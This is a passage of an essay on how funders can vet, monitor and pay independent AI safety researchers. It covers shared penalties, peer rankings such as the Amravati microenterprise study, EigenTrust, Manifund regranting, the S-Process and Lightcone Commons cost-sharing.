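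On-time submission improved. In a written answer in Hansard (1988), the education secretary, Kenneth Baker, credited "the firm application of sanctions" along with better research training. In the arts, the share of students submitting within four years rose from 34 percent in the early 1990s to 70 percent in 2000, according to Times Higher Education's *Funding threat a spur to arts PhD completion* (2001). The headline overstates the threat's effect, because the arts funder announced its penalty only in 2000. Departments below 50 percent lost funding for two years, and twelve were penalized. Times Higher Education's *British Academy cuts PhD years* reports a rise from 37 percent for students who started in 1987 to 45 percent for those who started in 1990, when the responsible board hadn't yet considered sanctions. Universities may have acted because they expected sanctions, but better training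 and changing habits could also explain the rise.

Such penalties are unfair when groups are small, because luck can decide the result. *Blacklisting Social Science Departments with Poor Ph.D. Submission Rates* examined an ESRC plan to blacklist institutions where fewer than one student in ten submitted within four years. Departments had between 2 and 79 students. If every student had an even chance of submitting on time, a department with two students would have a one in four chance of no on-time submissions, while one with 79 would almost never fall below one in ten. After adjusting for numbers, the paper found that true differences between institutions were probably small and that the raw rates were a poor basis for action. A group of five grantees is near the bottom of that size range. The Arts and Humanities Research Council later reduced the role of luck by also counting submissions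 over four years, with a threshold of 70 percent, according to the University of Cambridge's *AHRC Submission Rate*. A group of five that lasts six months has no such history.

Universities, unlike groups of independent researchers, also have staff whose job is to keep students on schedule. A university facing a penalty can hire a tutor or change its admissions policy, whereas the researcher's four colleagues can only encourage, help or complain. UKRI's *Statistics and questionnaires* describes the same division in reporting. The British research councils don't plan to punish students who fail to report their research outcomes, but they may consider an institution's response rate when it next applies for training grants.

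### Teams, cohorts and hosts in AI safety

AI Safety Camp, an online programme that has run since the late 2010s, comes close to the first and third designs. In its January to April 2026 edition, participants formed teams to work on projects the organisers had approved in advance. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, anyone with an idea and some research experience could apply to lead a project. Those accepted refined their plans with the organisers, then read applications, chose their team members and guided the work. AI Safety Camp says the teams met weekly.

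Each leader therefore did some of the selecting and monitoring that a grantmaker has no time for, and had a personal stake in doing it well. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists each team's work publicly and generally names the leader first. If a member disappears, the leader's project suffers, but nobody else in the programme loses money or their place.

Participants had very little money to forfeit. Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* lists the usual stipends as $1,500 for a leader and $1,000 for a team member, for participants who say they need one, with leaders first in line. When the organisers invited project leads for 2026, they had no stipend money. Such small sums attract few people who are only after the money, so the camp isn't evidence of whether weekly meetings would keep someone honest with $34,000. The camp's own funding is also precarious. In January 2026, Ellen's *12th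 Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought $20,000 to $90,000 for the next edition and had raised nothing yet.

Other cohorts offer more money and closer contact. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's summer 2026 fellowship offered $10,000 for nine weeks of in-person research, with free housing for fellows from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. People who eat lunch together every weekday find it hard to hide that they have stopped working. But the researcher would have to move to Massachusetts for the summer and find other money for the remaining four months of her project.

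A funder could ask its existing grantees to review one another instead. If the five met online for an hour every two weeks, each would spend 13 hours over six months, worth about $370 at the daily rate used earlier for staged payments, or under $2,000 for the group. Two formal reviews of each grantee would cost more than $9,000. The meetings would not stop payments to an idle grantee, so the savings are partly illusory, but they could improve the research itself, which a payment review seldom does. The Kolkata trial of weekly meetings gives some reason to hope that they would also keep people working, though that lender still expected repayment and the borrowers lived near one another.

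The fourth design is standard in universities. Under NSF's *Award Administration*, the organisation that receives an award is fully responsible for how the project is run and for its results. Independent researchers could create something similar. One proposal in online discussions of AI safety funding is that they form organisations, which would reduce the work for grantmakers and make the members more credible. This could work because, as *How to turn money into AI safety?* argues, research organisations can vet individuals more thoroughly than grantmakers can vet organisations. A supervisor who talks to someone every day for a week learns far more than a grantmaker does in an hour's interview, and can step in when a project goes wrong.

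An organisation that only provides a bank account or a room doesn't do this. The post was written at the EA Hotel, which houses people working on AI safety and similar causes. It notes that a donor can easily verify that the hotel exists and is full, but that doesn't show whether the guests' research is good. A host that checks the research needs experienced staff, which a new collective of five beginners doesn't have. The collective also has no earlier grants to lose, so a funder gains little from its promise to answer for its members.

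Some founder programmes produce organisations quickly. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents those from a programme run by Catalyze, including Lyra Research, which uses existing AI models to automate safety research. These new organisations could serve as hosts, but they need time to build a reputation they would be afraid to lose.

### Objections to shared penalties

Groups whose members answer for one another's results will choose safe projects. If five researchers each have a 95 percent chance of a minor publishable result, and renewal requires all of them to succeed, the group has a 77 percent chance of renewal. Replacing one of them with someone whose project has a 10 percent chance of a major result reduces this to 8 percent, so the others have a strong reason to keep her out. British doctoral students seem to have reacted similarly to deadlines. *Rules that rob our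 research* (Leonard and Coate, 2002) reports that University of London colleges responding to a survey agreed that students were choosing topics they could finish in time.

Penalizing conduct removes most of this problem, because a researcher who runs a risky experiment and reports what happened avoids the penalty. The rule has to allow for changes of plan. Leonard and Coate describe a student who told the ESRC in her annual review that she had moved her fieldwork from further to higher education, and lost her funding for not asking first. She got it back on appeal. Independent researchers should only have to tell the group and the funder about a change, since making colleagues responsible for holding each other to the original plan would make them enforce bad experiments.

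Newcomers may also find that nobody wants to be grouped with them. Soffer had this worry about small firms, and a rule the ESRC considered in 2011 would have created the same problem for individuals. Bournemouth University's *RCUK demand management week on the blog ESRC and demand management* (2011) explains that two weak proposals within two years would have brought a one-year ban, and that each failure would have counted against both the lead applicant and the co-applicants. An established professor would therefore have had a reason to hesitate before signing a beginner's application.

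Hosts can also exclude people. According to Budd, when the ESRC moved its doctoral funding from departments to training centres, it received 57 applications involving 98 institutions and approved only 21 centres, partly because of budget cuts. A funder can reduce this exclusion by forming groups itself, or by exempting first-time grantees' colleagues from any penalty. But if the funder forms the groups, it loses the information members would have revealed by choosing one another, and the exemption removes the penalty where the funder knows least. People with no contacts in the field must still be able to apply individually.

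Shared penalties can also encourage silence. Suppose the researcher learns that a colleague has done nothing, and the funder has an even chance of spotting his fake report. If she tells the funder, all five lose their renewals, but if she says nothing, they keep them half the time. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) model people who can collude and who know more about a shared project than the person paying for it. They find that how the rewards are divided among these people becomes important.

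The funder should let grantees who report a problem keep their own renewals, and penalise only those who knew about it and hid it. Grantees would then not lose funding for telling the truth, though they may still lose a friend. A rival could abuse the rule by making a false accusation, so the funder would need to check the evidence, such as whether the code exists, before punishing anyone. These checks take staff time, but only for the few groups where someone complains.

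Finally, a whole group can fail at once. If all five members depend on one company's model and the company withdraws it in the third month, they may all miss their deadlines, much as a flood could ruin a whole Grameen group. The funder can easily excuse this because it can confirm the withdrawal itself. A single dropout is more awkward, because if one member quits in the second month and the others immediately lose their renewals, they have lost a reason to carry on. The seventh EU programme let partners add or remove a participant, and gave the Commission 45 days to object. A similar rule would let the remaining four report the departure and either replace him or continue without him, without losing their renewals.

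## Vetting applicants through the people who know their work

Colleagues know things about an applicant that her proposal can't show, so they can help a funder even if they aren't responsible for one another's grants. A former officemate knows whether she finishes projects and admits when an experiment goes wrong. But the officemate may be biased, either as her friend or as a competitor for the same money. An experiment with small businesses in India measured how much acquaintances know and how much they distort their answers when a grant is at stake.

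### What a funder can find out about a stranger

A written proposal shows whether the researcher understands her question. If she wants to know whether a lie detector survives further training, for example, a careful reader can see whether she has chosen sensible models and whether she can tell a failed method from a bug in her code, but learns little about whether she will finish. Applicants can game a proposal by using fashionable vocabulary, or by getting an experienced friend or a language model to write it. Proposals also disadvantage people who write poor English or have never seen a successful application.

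A work sample, such as a short paper or a folder of code, shows that somebody finished something, but applicants can submit only the one experiment that worked or present a joint paper as mostly their own. A funder can ask the coauthors to divide the credit. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) mentions Spliddit, an online fair-division tool that does this for joint projects with a formula based on the team members' own reports. Work samples also favour people who could afford to do unpaid work, and count against those whose best work belongs to a former employer.

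A small trial grant lets the funder watch the researcher do part of the real job. With $500 of computing credits, she could test her detector on one small model, and the funder would see how she handles the first setback. She could game the trial by choosing an easy part of the work or secretly finishing it beforehand. Trials are also easier for people with free evenings than for parents or people with two jobs.

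References cover months of behaviour that the funder never saw. But the applicant picks the referee, who probably likes her and wants her to get the money. Funders can learn more by asking for a comparison ("Where would she rank among the last five people you supervised?") or by calling someone she didn't name. Self-taught researchers may have no referee, and someone who fell out with a supervisor may have only a hostile one.

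With a nomination, an expert recommends a researcher before she applies. In the grant programme described in *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. It had little capacity to evaluate applications, though it planned to open public calls later. The programme was funded by a $12 million grant from what is now Coefficient Giving. It was open to independent researchers as well as academics, but all four of the grants FAR.AI lists went to people at universities. Four grants are too few to show that nominations favour academics, but experts can only nominate people they have heard of. Two professors could also trade favours by nominating each other's students.

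### Neighbours who ranked one another in India

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether acquaintances can pick out who will make the best use of a grant. They recruited 1,345 owners of tiny businesses, such as tailors, food sellers and grocers, on the outskirts of the city of Amravati. The owners had no permanent paid staff and earned about $2.50 a day on average.

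The researchers put near neighbours into groups of about five and invited one group at a time to the town hall. Behind a privacy screen, each person ranked everyone in the group, including herself, by how much a $100 grant would raise their monthly profits. Animated videos explained that the ranking should reflect the gain from the grant, not the size of the business. A lottery then gave $100 to a third of the participants.

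Because chance picked the winners, the researchers could test the rankings by comparing winners and losers whom neighbours had ranked equally highly.

On average, a grant returned 9.4 percent of its value each month. The return was between 24 and 30 percent for people whose neighbours ranked them in the top third, and indistinguishable from zero for everyone else. Hussam and colleagues calculate that giving the money to the top third would have roughly tripled the total return. Highly ranked winners bought more equipment and worked longer hours, so part of the gain was payment for their own labour. Subtracting an estimated wage for that labour lowers the top third's return to about 23 percent.

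A good questionnaire might have done as well. The original paper found the neighbours' rankings about as informative as a long list of facts, such as each owner's education and the size of the business. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in the table that made this comparison. With the error fixed, the questionnaire did slightly better than the neighbours on profits and clearly better on household income, and the two together did better than either alone.

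| How the top third was chosen | Monthly return, measured by profits | Monthly return, measured by household income |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' rankings | 24% | 30% |
| Questionnaire | 26% | 40% |
| Both | 38% | 47% |

Some popular summaries predate the correction. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019) calls asking neighbours far more effective than methods based on business characteristics, and J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* gives the questionnaire's return as 13.6 percent. A grantmaker with a decent application form should treat peer opinion as a valuable addition to it.

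### Rankings that decide who gets money

Half of the groups heard that whoever their neighbours ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets. The researchers checked the rankings of income, profits and assets against earlier surveys. With money at stake, one person's rankings were 34 percent less accurate, and a group's average rankings were 30 percent less accurate. People moved relatives and close friends up the list. Some may also have wanted to help poorer neighbours.

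Everyone predicted the gains from a grant before hearing about the extra tickets. The returns of 24 to 30 percent therefore come from rankings that people gave when they had nothing to gain by lying. If the top third's advantage over the average also shrank by 30 percent, its return would be about 20 to 24 percent, still more than double the average.

The researchers also tried paying people to answer honestly. They couldn't observe any one person's true return, so they used the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores each answer against what other people say. Suppose Meena, Ravi and Sunita all know a tailor. Each says whether he is a good prospect and forecasts how likely the others are to say yes. Ravi forecasts 50 percent. The method raises his forecast to 60 percent if Meena says yes and lowers it to 40 percent if she says no. Meena's pay depends on how well this adjusted forecast,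 y, predicts Sunita's answer. Meena gets 2y − y² if Sunita says yes and 1 − y² if Sunita says no.

If Meena privately thinks well of the tailor, she has reason to expect Sunita to agree, perhaps with a 70 percent chance. Saying yes then earns her 0.78 on average, and saying no earns 0.70. A second payment rewards her own forecast. Surveyors didn't show participants these formulas and told them only that honest people would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, two-thirds of a day's wage.

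When people reported privately and money was at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of their reports about others. That estimate is imprecise. With private and public reports pooled, the gain was smaller and just missed statistical significance, but it was still large enough to offset most of the accuracy lost when money was at stake. Payments did not improve the accuracy of what people said about themselves. Letting neighbours see one another's rankings doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had no detectable effect when money was.

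The truth payments cost only about 40 cents per person per question, but they reward agreement, which is a weakness in a professional community. If Meena, Ravi and Sunita agree beforehand to say yes about everybody and to forecast that everyone will say yes, all three get the maximum payment. The privacy screens in Amravati prevented this, but researchers who share a group chat could easily arrange it.

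### How AI safety researchers differ from the shopkeepers

Some of the conditions in Amravati also hold among researchers. People who share an office or a mentor see one another's failed experiments, and researchers surely differ in how much they would achieve with a grant. They also have friends they might favour, and a $34,000 grant gives them a much stronger reason to do so than people had in Amravati.

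The neighbours' familiarity with one another is harder to match. They reported visiting one another an average of 22 times in the previous month, and almost always recognised the others in their group. An independent researcher in Bangalore may have met the people rating her only once, at a conference. *Friend-Based Ranking* (2018) describes an experiment in Indonesia in which communities decided who was poor enough for aid, and made fewer mistakes where people were more densely connected. Peer ratings are therefore likely to work better for people in places like Berkeley or London, whom funders can already find, than for the isolated applicants funders most need help with.

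Research also has no monthly profit figure. Nobody can run the Amravati test on alignment grants within a year, because it may take much longer to learn which results were useful. A funder would probably have to judge grants by reputation, which raises a problem Hussam and colleagues note in their own data. An owner who exaggerates her profits may mislead both her neighbours and the surveyors, which makes the neighbours look well informed. Similarly, a researcher who oversells her work can impress both the colleagues who rate her and the people who decide two years later whether the grant succeeded.

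Specialist knowledge probably also matters more in AI safety than it did in Amravati, where there was no reliable sign that people ranked others in their own trade more accurately. Few people could judge all three of these grants, which Manifund listed as pending from the grantmaking.ai round: $30,000 for classifying computer workloads with hardware sensors, $15,000 for formalising mathematical safety research and $19,650 for monitoring China's AI registry.

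### How far reviewers agree

Well-informed people often disagree about the same person. In Amravati, group members all gave someone the same rank for expected gains in fewer than 15 percent of cases. When nothing was at stake, one person's rankings of income, profits and assets correlated at about 0.16 with the survey answers, and the average of a whole group's rankings correlated at 0.24. If each person has four equally good raters, that improvement implies that any two raters' rankings correlate at only about 0.3. On the same assumptions, averaging two raters would raise the correlation with the survey answers to 0.20, and averaging any number of raters would not raise it above 0.30.

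Experts can differ just as widely. In the first trial of impact certificates, one judge recommended paying 50 times the median for the same project. By 2023, most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund each went to a single manager, with the chair as a second reader, so an applicant's chances may have depended a good deal on which manager evaluated her proposal. Two or three short opinions, written before the reviewers talk to each other, would probably be more useful than one long one.

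### Trust scores passed through a network

A donor in the online discussion *Alignment Fellowship* was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked. He wanted members of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, to choose the recipients. Each member could nominate anyone in the world and would have one vote, which they could delegate.

Most commenters liked the grants but not the voting. One objected that researchers would spend their time campaigning instead of applying, and that being good at research doesn't make someone good at judging researchers. Another suggested prediction markets on which proposals a respected but busy expert would like best, and someone answered that the winners would then share that expert's blind spots. Someone also proposed ten nominators whose identities would be secret even from one another. The donor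 liked the secrecy but doubted that he could make the final choice himself.

The most developed alternative was EigenTrust, in which people rate one another's judgement and ratings from people with high scores count for more. Person i's score is tᵢ = a·pᵢ + (1 − a)·Σⱼ cⱼᵢtⱼ, where cⱼᵢ is the share of j's trust that goes to i, pᵢ is the trust the funder gives i at the start, and a is the fraction of all trust that returns to the funder's starting allocation in each round.

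Suppose the funder starts with Ana, a researcher it knows well, and sets a at 20 percent. Four people divide their trust as follows:

- Ana gives half to Ben and half to Chloe.
- Ben gives half to Ana and half to Chloe.
- Chloe gives half to Ana and half to Dev, a newcomer.
- Dev gives everything to Chloe.

Ana begins with all 100 points. In the first round, 20 points return to her and the other 80 are divided according to her ratings, so Ben and Chloe get 40 each. In the second round, Ana gets the 20 returning points plus 16 each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of 52. Ben now has 8, Chloe has 24 and Dev has 16. After many rounds, the scores settle at 39 for Ana, 16 for Ben, 32 for Chloe and 13 for Dev. The funder has never met Dev, but he has a score because people it trusts also trust Chloe.

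Chloe and Dev can raise their scores without doing any research if Chloe stops rating Ana and gives all her trust to Dev, who already gives all of his to Chloe. The pair still receives points from Ana and Ben, but now loses points only when the method returns them to Ana.

| Person | Honest ratings, 20% returns | Clique, 20% returns | Honest ratings, 50% returns | Clique, 50% returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
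| Ana | 39 | 24 | 59 | 53 |
| Ben | 16 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Chloe | 32 | 37 | 21 | 22 |
| Dev | 13 | 30 | 5 | 11 |

When 20 percent of the trust returns to Ana in each round, the pair's combined score rises from 45 to 67 (rounded), and Dev's score more than doubles. If none returned to her, the pair would end up with all the points. Returning half limits the damage, but it also leaves most of the points with Ana, whom the funder had already chosen.

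EigenTrust gives a score of zero to two strangers who endorse only each other, because no trust reaches them from anyone else. But it does favour a clique with one respected member, like Chloe, though the commenter who proposed it thought it would make cliques visible without favouring them. Others in the discussion suggested showing on a person's profile when they have endorsed only a few people, which would reveal that Chloe had done so. However, members of a small group with an unusual research agenda might also endorse only a few people, because they sincerely think nobody else is working on the right problem.

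The method also gives no score to a talented person nobody in the network knows. The commenter soon sent the donor a working demonstration, but the donor hadn't yet decided whether to run the fellowship.

### Money that stays among friends

Funders can end up favouring a clique even without a formula. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund left after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors to the field. The former manager later said that one reason for not returning was that money had moved mainly within existing social circles, with fairly little supervision. Fund managers had a good deal of power, but they were busy people working part-time with little training. The former manager wanted full-time managers and a wider pool of recruits, but admitted to never having done the hiring.

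The usual reply is that personal knowledge is often the best evidence. Manifund tells its regrantors that good grants are often "local", meaning they go to people the regrantor knows but large funders don't. A commenter in the fellowship discussion described paying about $12,000 for a mathematics PhD to study for a year. That person later found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models misbehave, and the work was for a time among the most popular on the Alignment Forum. The commenter added that frugal geniuses aren't rare if you hang out in the right places. This is a funder's account of its own success, and it may not reassure people who lack access to those places.

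The Amravati results support both sides, since the same neighbours knew who would use the money well and pushed their friends up the list. A fund could find out which effect is stronger in its own decisions by recording which reviewers knew each applicant and how they scored them, then comparing grants to friends with grants to strangers that had the same score. If the friends' projects turned out worse, the reviewers had been too generous to them.

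### Ways to limit favouritism

Open applications let strangers apply but don't stop reviewers from preferring people they know. The former manager criticised the Long-Term Future Fund even though it took applications from anyone at any time. The fund's former chair thought open applications had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the reviewers themselves. According to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers noted possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, and their colleagues then decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. The fund had no precise definition of a conflict, and the group had always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) drafted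 a policy to cover more than direct financial interests, which the general rules already covered.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude information, because the person with the conflict may be the only one who has worked with the applicant. Applicants can also lose grants, as when Astral Codex Ten turned down some people in 2025 because of complicated conflicts of interest. A better rule would have the conflicted reviewer disclose the relationship, write down what they know, and leave the decision to others.

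In a blind first reading, reviewers score a proposal before they learn who wrote it. This would help researchers with no contacts, because their plans would get the same reading as a famous person's. But in a small field reviewers can often guess the author from the topic, and if names stayed hidden, they would have to ignore past work, one of the better predictors of success. A fund can get much of the benefit by revealing the name after the first score and asking reviewers to explain any change, so that colleagues can ask for evidence if a score rises because of vague praise.

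Applications to the 2026 round of the grantmaking.ai platform were mostly public, and anyone could join to comment on projects or endorse them. The organisers set aside $100,000 of the round's $1 million for the best commenters to give away as grants. They also offered funders access to reviewers' private comments, which is sensible because few people will publicly call a colleague's project weak.

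Public endorsements let outsiders see who vouched for whom, and a stranger can earn influence by writing good comments. But they also reward popularity again, because someone with fifty friends can collect fifty endorsements. In Amravati, publicity didn't make people more accurate once money was at stake, while payments for truthful answers probably did. The commenters' budgets come closer to such payments only if the organisers choose winners whose judgements turned out to be right. The organisers will have some evidence for this, because anyone can compare the grantees' quarterly updates with what endorsers and critics wrote before the money went out.

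## Delegating decisions to regrantors and evaluators

The commenters who won budgets in the grantmaking.ai round became small grantmakers. Two larger schemes in AI safety also delegate funding decisions. In Manifund's regranting programme, each regrantor decides alone. In the S-Process, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software calculates who pays for what.

### When a first $100,000 beats a last $100,000

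Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The professional may well be the better judge but can't know everyone, and the last grants from a large budget go to projects that barely made the list. An engineer in another city may know two people with excellent plans who have never applied for funding.

Suppose a full-time grantmaker gives away $10 million in steps of $100,000, and the good each step does falls steadily from 10 points for the first to 4 for the hundredth. A regrantor is a worse judge but knows a few good people the grantmaker has never met. The regrantor's first $100,000 is worth 6 points, the second 5 and the third 4. A donor who moves $1 million from the end of the grantmaker's budget to ten such regrantors gets 60 points instead of about 43. Moving a second million to the same ten people gets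 50 points instead of about 49. This supports giving small budgets to many regrantors rather than large budgets to a few.

Delegation also fails if regrantors pick people the grantmaker would have funded anyway, because those regrants only free the grantmaker's money for the next projects on its list. If half their choices are like this, the first million is worth about 52 points. If all of them are, it is worth 43, the same as without any regrantors. Manifund warns its regrantors that neither it nor its donors are excited about replacing Coefficient's money.

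The grantmaker's last grants must also be clearly worse than the first, and it isn't obvious that they are. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has helped allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money four times, says he would happily have seen his choices in its 2026 round get vastly more money than the round had. If good projects can use that much more money, the last $100,000 does nearly as much good as the first. But Mowshowitz was also short of time. Each of the round's evaluators was supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. Regrantors could help with that shortage even if the professional grantmakers still had good projects left to fund.

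Somebody also has to choose the regrantors well, because Manifund's claim is about many people, not everyone. Manifund was raising money for the programme when it made the claim, and it offers no side-by-side comparison. An outsider could make one by scoring a mix of regrants and a large funder's lowest-ranked grants without knowing which were which.

### How a regrant gets made

Donors can support Manifund's programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new one. Manifund asks them for an extra 5 percent towards its own costs.

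Manifund then picks the regrantors. For 2025 it wanted people with good judgement of projects and people, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they already had money to give. One exception was Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a philanthropic advisory organisation that rarely considers grants below $200,000. By 2026 Manifund was keen to invite more professionals, because they come across grants that are too small or too strange for their employers.

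Each regrantor in 2025 got a budget of at least $100,000. Regrantors can fund a proposal that someone has posted, or find someone and ask for a proposal. Neel Nanda, a regrantor who leads research at Google DeepMind on how neural networks work internally, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Regrantors usually publish their reasons on the project's page.

A Manifund regrantor can recommend a grant without any other regrantor's agreement. Manifund's staff then approve the project, get the grantee to sign an agreement, arrange fiscal sponsorship if necessary and send the money, which can arrive within a week of the recommendation. Regrantors are glad to leave this work to someone else. Manifund quotes Scott Alexander as saying "Sending money is terrible" after he ran the first Astral Codex Ten round himself.

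When one regrantor makes a grant, others can see it and add money. Evan Hubinger backed Timaeus first, and Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd joined because of his endorsement. Manifund counts this as a benefit, and it does fill a project's budget quickly. But when two regrantors follow a third, only one person has really judged the project, and a mistake by that person wastes money from three budgets.

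A regrantor can also pay in stages. Joel Becker gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI progress, in four payments between July and December 2025, so he could have stopped at any point.

Manifund tops up the budgets of regrantors who make exciting grants, and this is the programme's main incentive. But Manifund has to decide on top-ups within a year or so, long before most of the research has proved useful or useless, so it will tend to reward grants that sound good.

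### What regrantors have paid for

By July 2026 the programme had paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 are what remains after subtracting the 2025 cycle.

| Cycle | Regrantors | Grants | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | Not stated | 185 | About $3.1 million |
| 2025 (April 2025 to June 2026) | 13 | 146 | $2.0 million |
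| 2026 | 10–15 planned at minimum, 35 hoped for | No total published | Target of $2 million to $5 million |

Many of the 2025 grants were small, with a median between $6,000 and $7,000. Kidd paid $502 for someone to travel from China to a conference on controlling AI systems. Becker gave $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety research, nearly as much as the researcher with the lie detector wants for six months. Few other funders would have handled both of these grants.

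Although there were 146 grants, the money was highly concentrated. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43 percent of the total. A quarter of the money went to two organisations, Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure (which runs the forum LessWrong). The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported both in 2025. Nanda and Becker together gave away about 40 percent of the total, while three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced made none of the 146 grants.

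One regrantor's explanation suggests why this happens. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, but said he had wanted to use the budget for a different kind of grant. He had meant to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Perhaps he found too few good people, or had too little time to look for them. Either would limit how far a programme like this can grow, because an established organisation is the easiest place to put leftover money. But there was a better reason than convenience to fund Lightcone. Lauren Mangla, who gave it $50,000, thought it had more trouble than most organisations raising money from the usual funders.

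For 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would have given $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more, leaving $1 million for top-ups and other costs. It later published a wish list of 34 people, some of whom had not yet agreed, and proposed $50,000 for each if it raised $2 million.

Manifund also invited people to regrant their own money, with a minimum of $50,000. It particularly had AI company employees in mind because they have made good regrantors and many now have money to give. Leo Gao's microgrants were the pilot. Someone spending her own money has good reason to spend it carefully, and no donor has to trust her. But she qualifies by having the money, whether or not she judges projects well, and if she works for an AI company, she may be slow to fund research that embarrasses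 it.

The amount the 2026 programme raised doesn't appear to be public. Regrantors made 47 grants worth about $840,000 between January and June, but these belong to the 2025 cycle. Donors gave $7 million through Manifund by October, but that total includes gifts that no regrantor chose. Gao's grants are the clearest example of the self-funded model.

### How the S-Process splits a bill

The S-Process (the S stands for "simulation") was developed at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, as Shapira (2026), one of the fund's evaluators, recounts in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

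For each application, every evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, a research group's first $100,000 might be extremely valuable and its fifth $100,000 hardly worth giving. The evaluators discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and he can adjust the result before settling the grants. Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, which produced $34.3 million in recommended grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

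When a project has more than one potential funder, somebody has to decide who pays. Lightspeed Grants, which Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023 using a version of the S-Process, describes a game of "donor-chicken" in which each donor waits for another to pay first. While they wait, the applicant can't plan. If they don't wait, they may each pay in full and give the project more than any of them thought it needed.

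In Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, each funder submits a funding order, a list of what she would pay for first, second and so on until her money ran out. Funders who want the same thing share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and another has $5 million, roughly the sums that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz tentatively pledged to the first round. The first wants to give a project up to $100,000, and the second up to $150,000.

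| | Funder with $10 million | Funder with $5 million | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to fund | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000, which only the second wants to fund | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| If each had paid in full without consulting the other | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

Sharing saves the first funder $33,333 and the second $66,667, and each saving goes to the next item in that funder's order. If that item is also in another funder's order, sharing it can produce another saving. The Lightspeed software worked out what each evaluator would fund alone and refunded the overlaps, so if four evaluators each gave the same group $1,000, each got $750 back. The refunds went to the evaluators' next choices, and the software repeated these steps until almost nothing was left to refund.

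A funder can still cheat. If the second funder pretends not to care about the project, the first pays the whole $100,000 and the second keeps $83,333 for something else. The project ends up with $50,000 less, but the second funder may find that acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little but says they can't do it without being obvious. That defence is reasonable among a dozen people who know one another and expect to meet again, but it will get weaker as strangers join.

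Whenever one funder makes a change, all the others get a chance to respond, so a round ends only when every funder has approved the final allocation. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars those who don't pay from later rounds.

### Following someone else's order

Funders can include evaluators as well as projects in their funding orders. A donor with $5 million might think Alice is the best judge and let her direct the first $2 million. The donor might then expect Alice's next choices to be no better than Bob's first ones, and split the following $2 million between them. Alice treats the money she receives as a budget and works down her own order, sharing costs with everyone who likes the same projects. She doesn't know in advance how much she will receive, so she has to rank far more projects than she expects to fund.

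Delegating saves donors time. *Lightcone Commons* estimates that a funder needs about 50 hours to choose projects directly, but about 10 to read enough of the evaluators' writing to choose among the evaluators. A funder who brings in an evaluator she already trusts may need only two or three. An evaluator needs 40 to 50 hours to start and another 20 to 30 each quarter.

Lightcone Commons dropped some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules to reduce this workload. The older fund expects every evaluator to skim every application, and at least one evaluator to investigate each one. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, as Mowshowitz planned to do. This should give them more time for the applications they read, but an unknown applicant is no longer guaranteed that any evaluator will look at hers. Before evaluators see an application, Lightcone's staff give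 it several ratings of one to five stars. A commenter asked whether the staff's views would influence who gets funded. They easily could, since evaluators with hundreds of applications to choose from will probably start with those rated five stars.

### Grants that can't wait for the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets selected people make speculation grants, which are paid before the round ends. For most applicants, an approved speculation grant has also been the way to guarantee a full evaluation, although evaluators can now admit others. Lightspeed Grants had a similar scheme for applicants who needed an answer within 14 days, and it planned to adjust each early grantor's budget based on how well their grants turned out.

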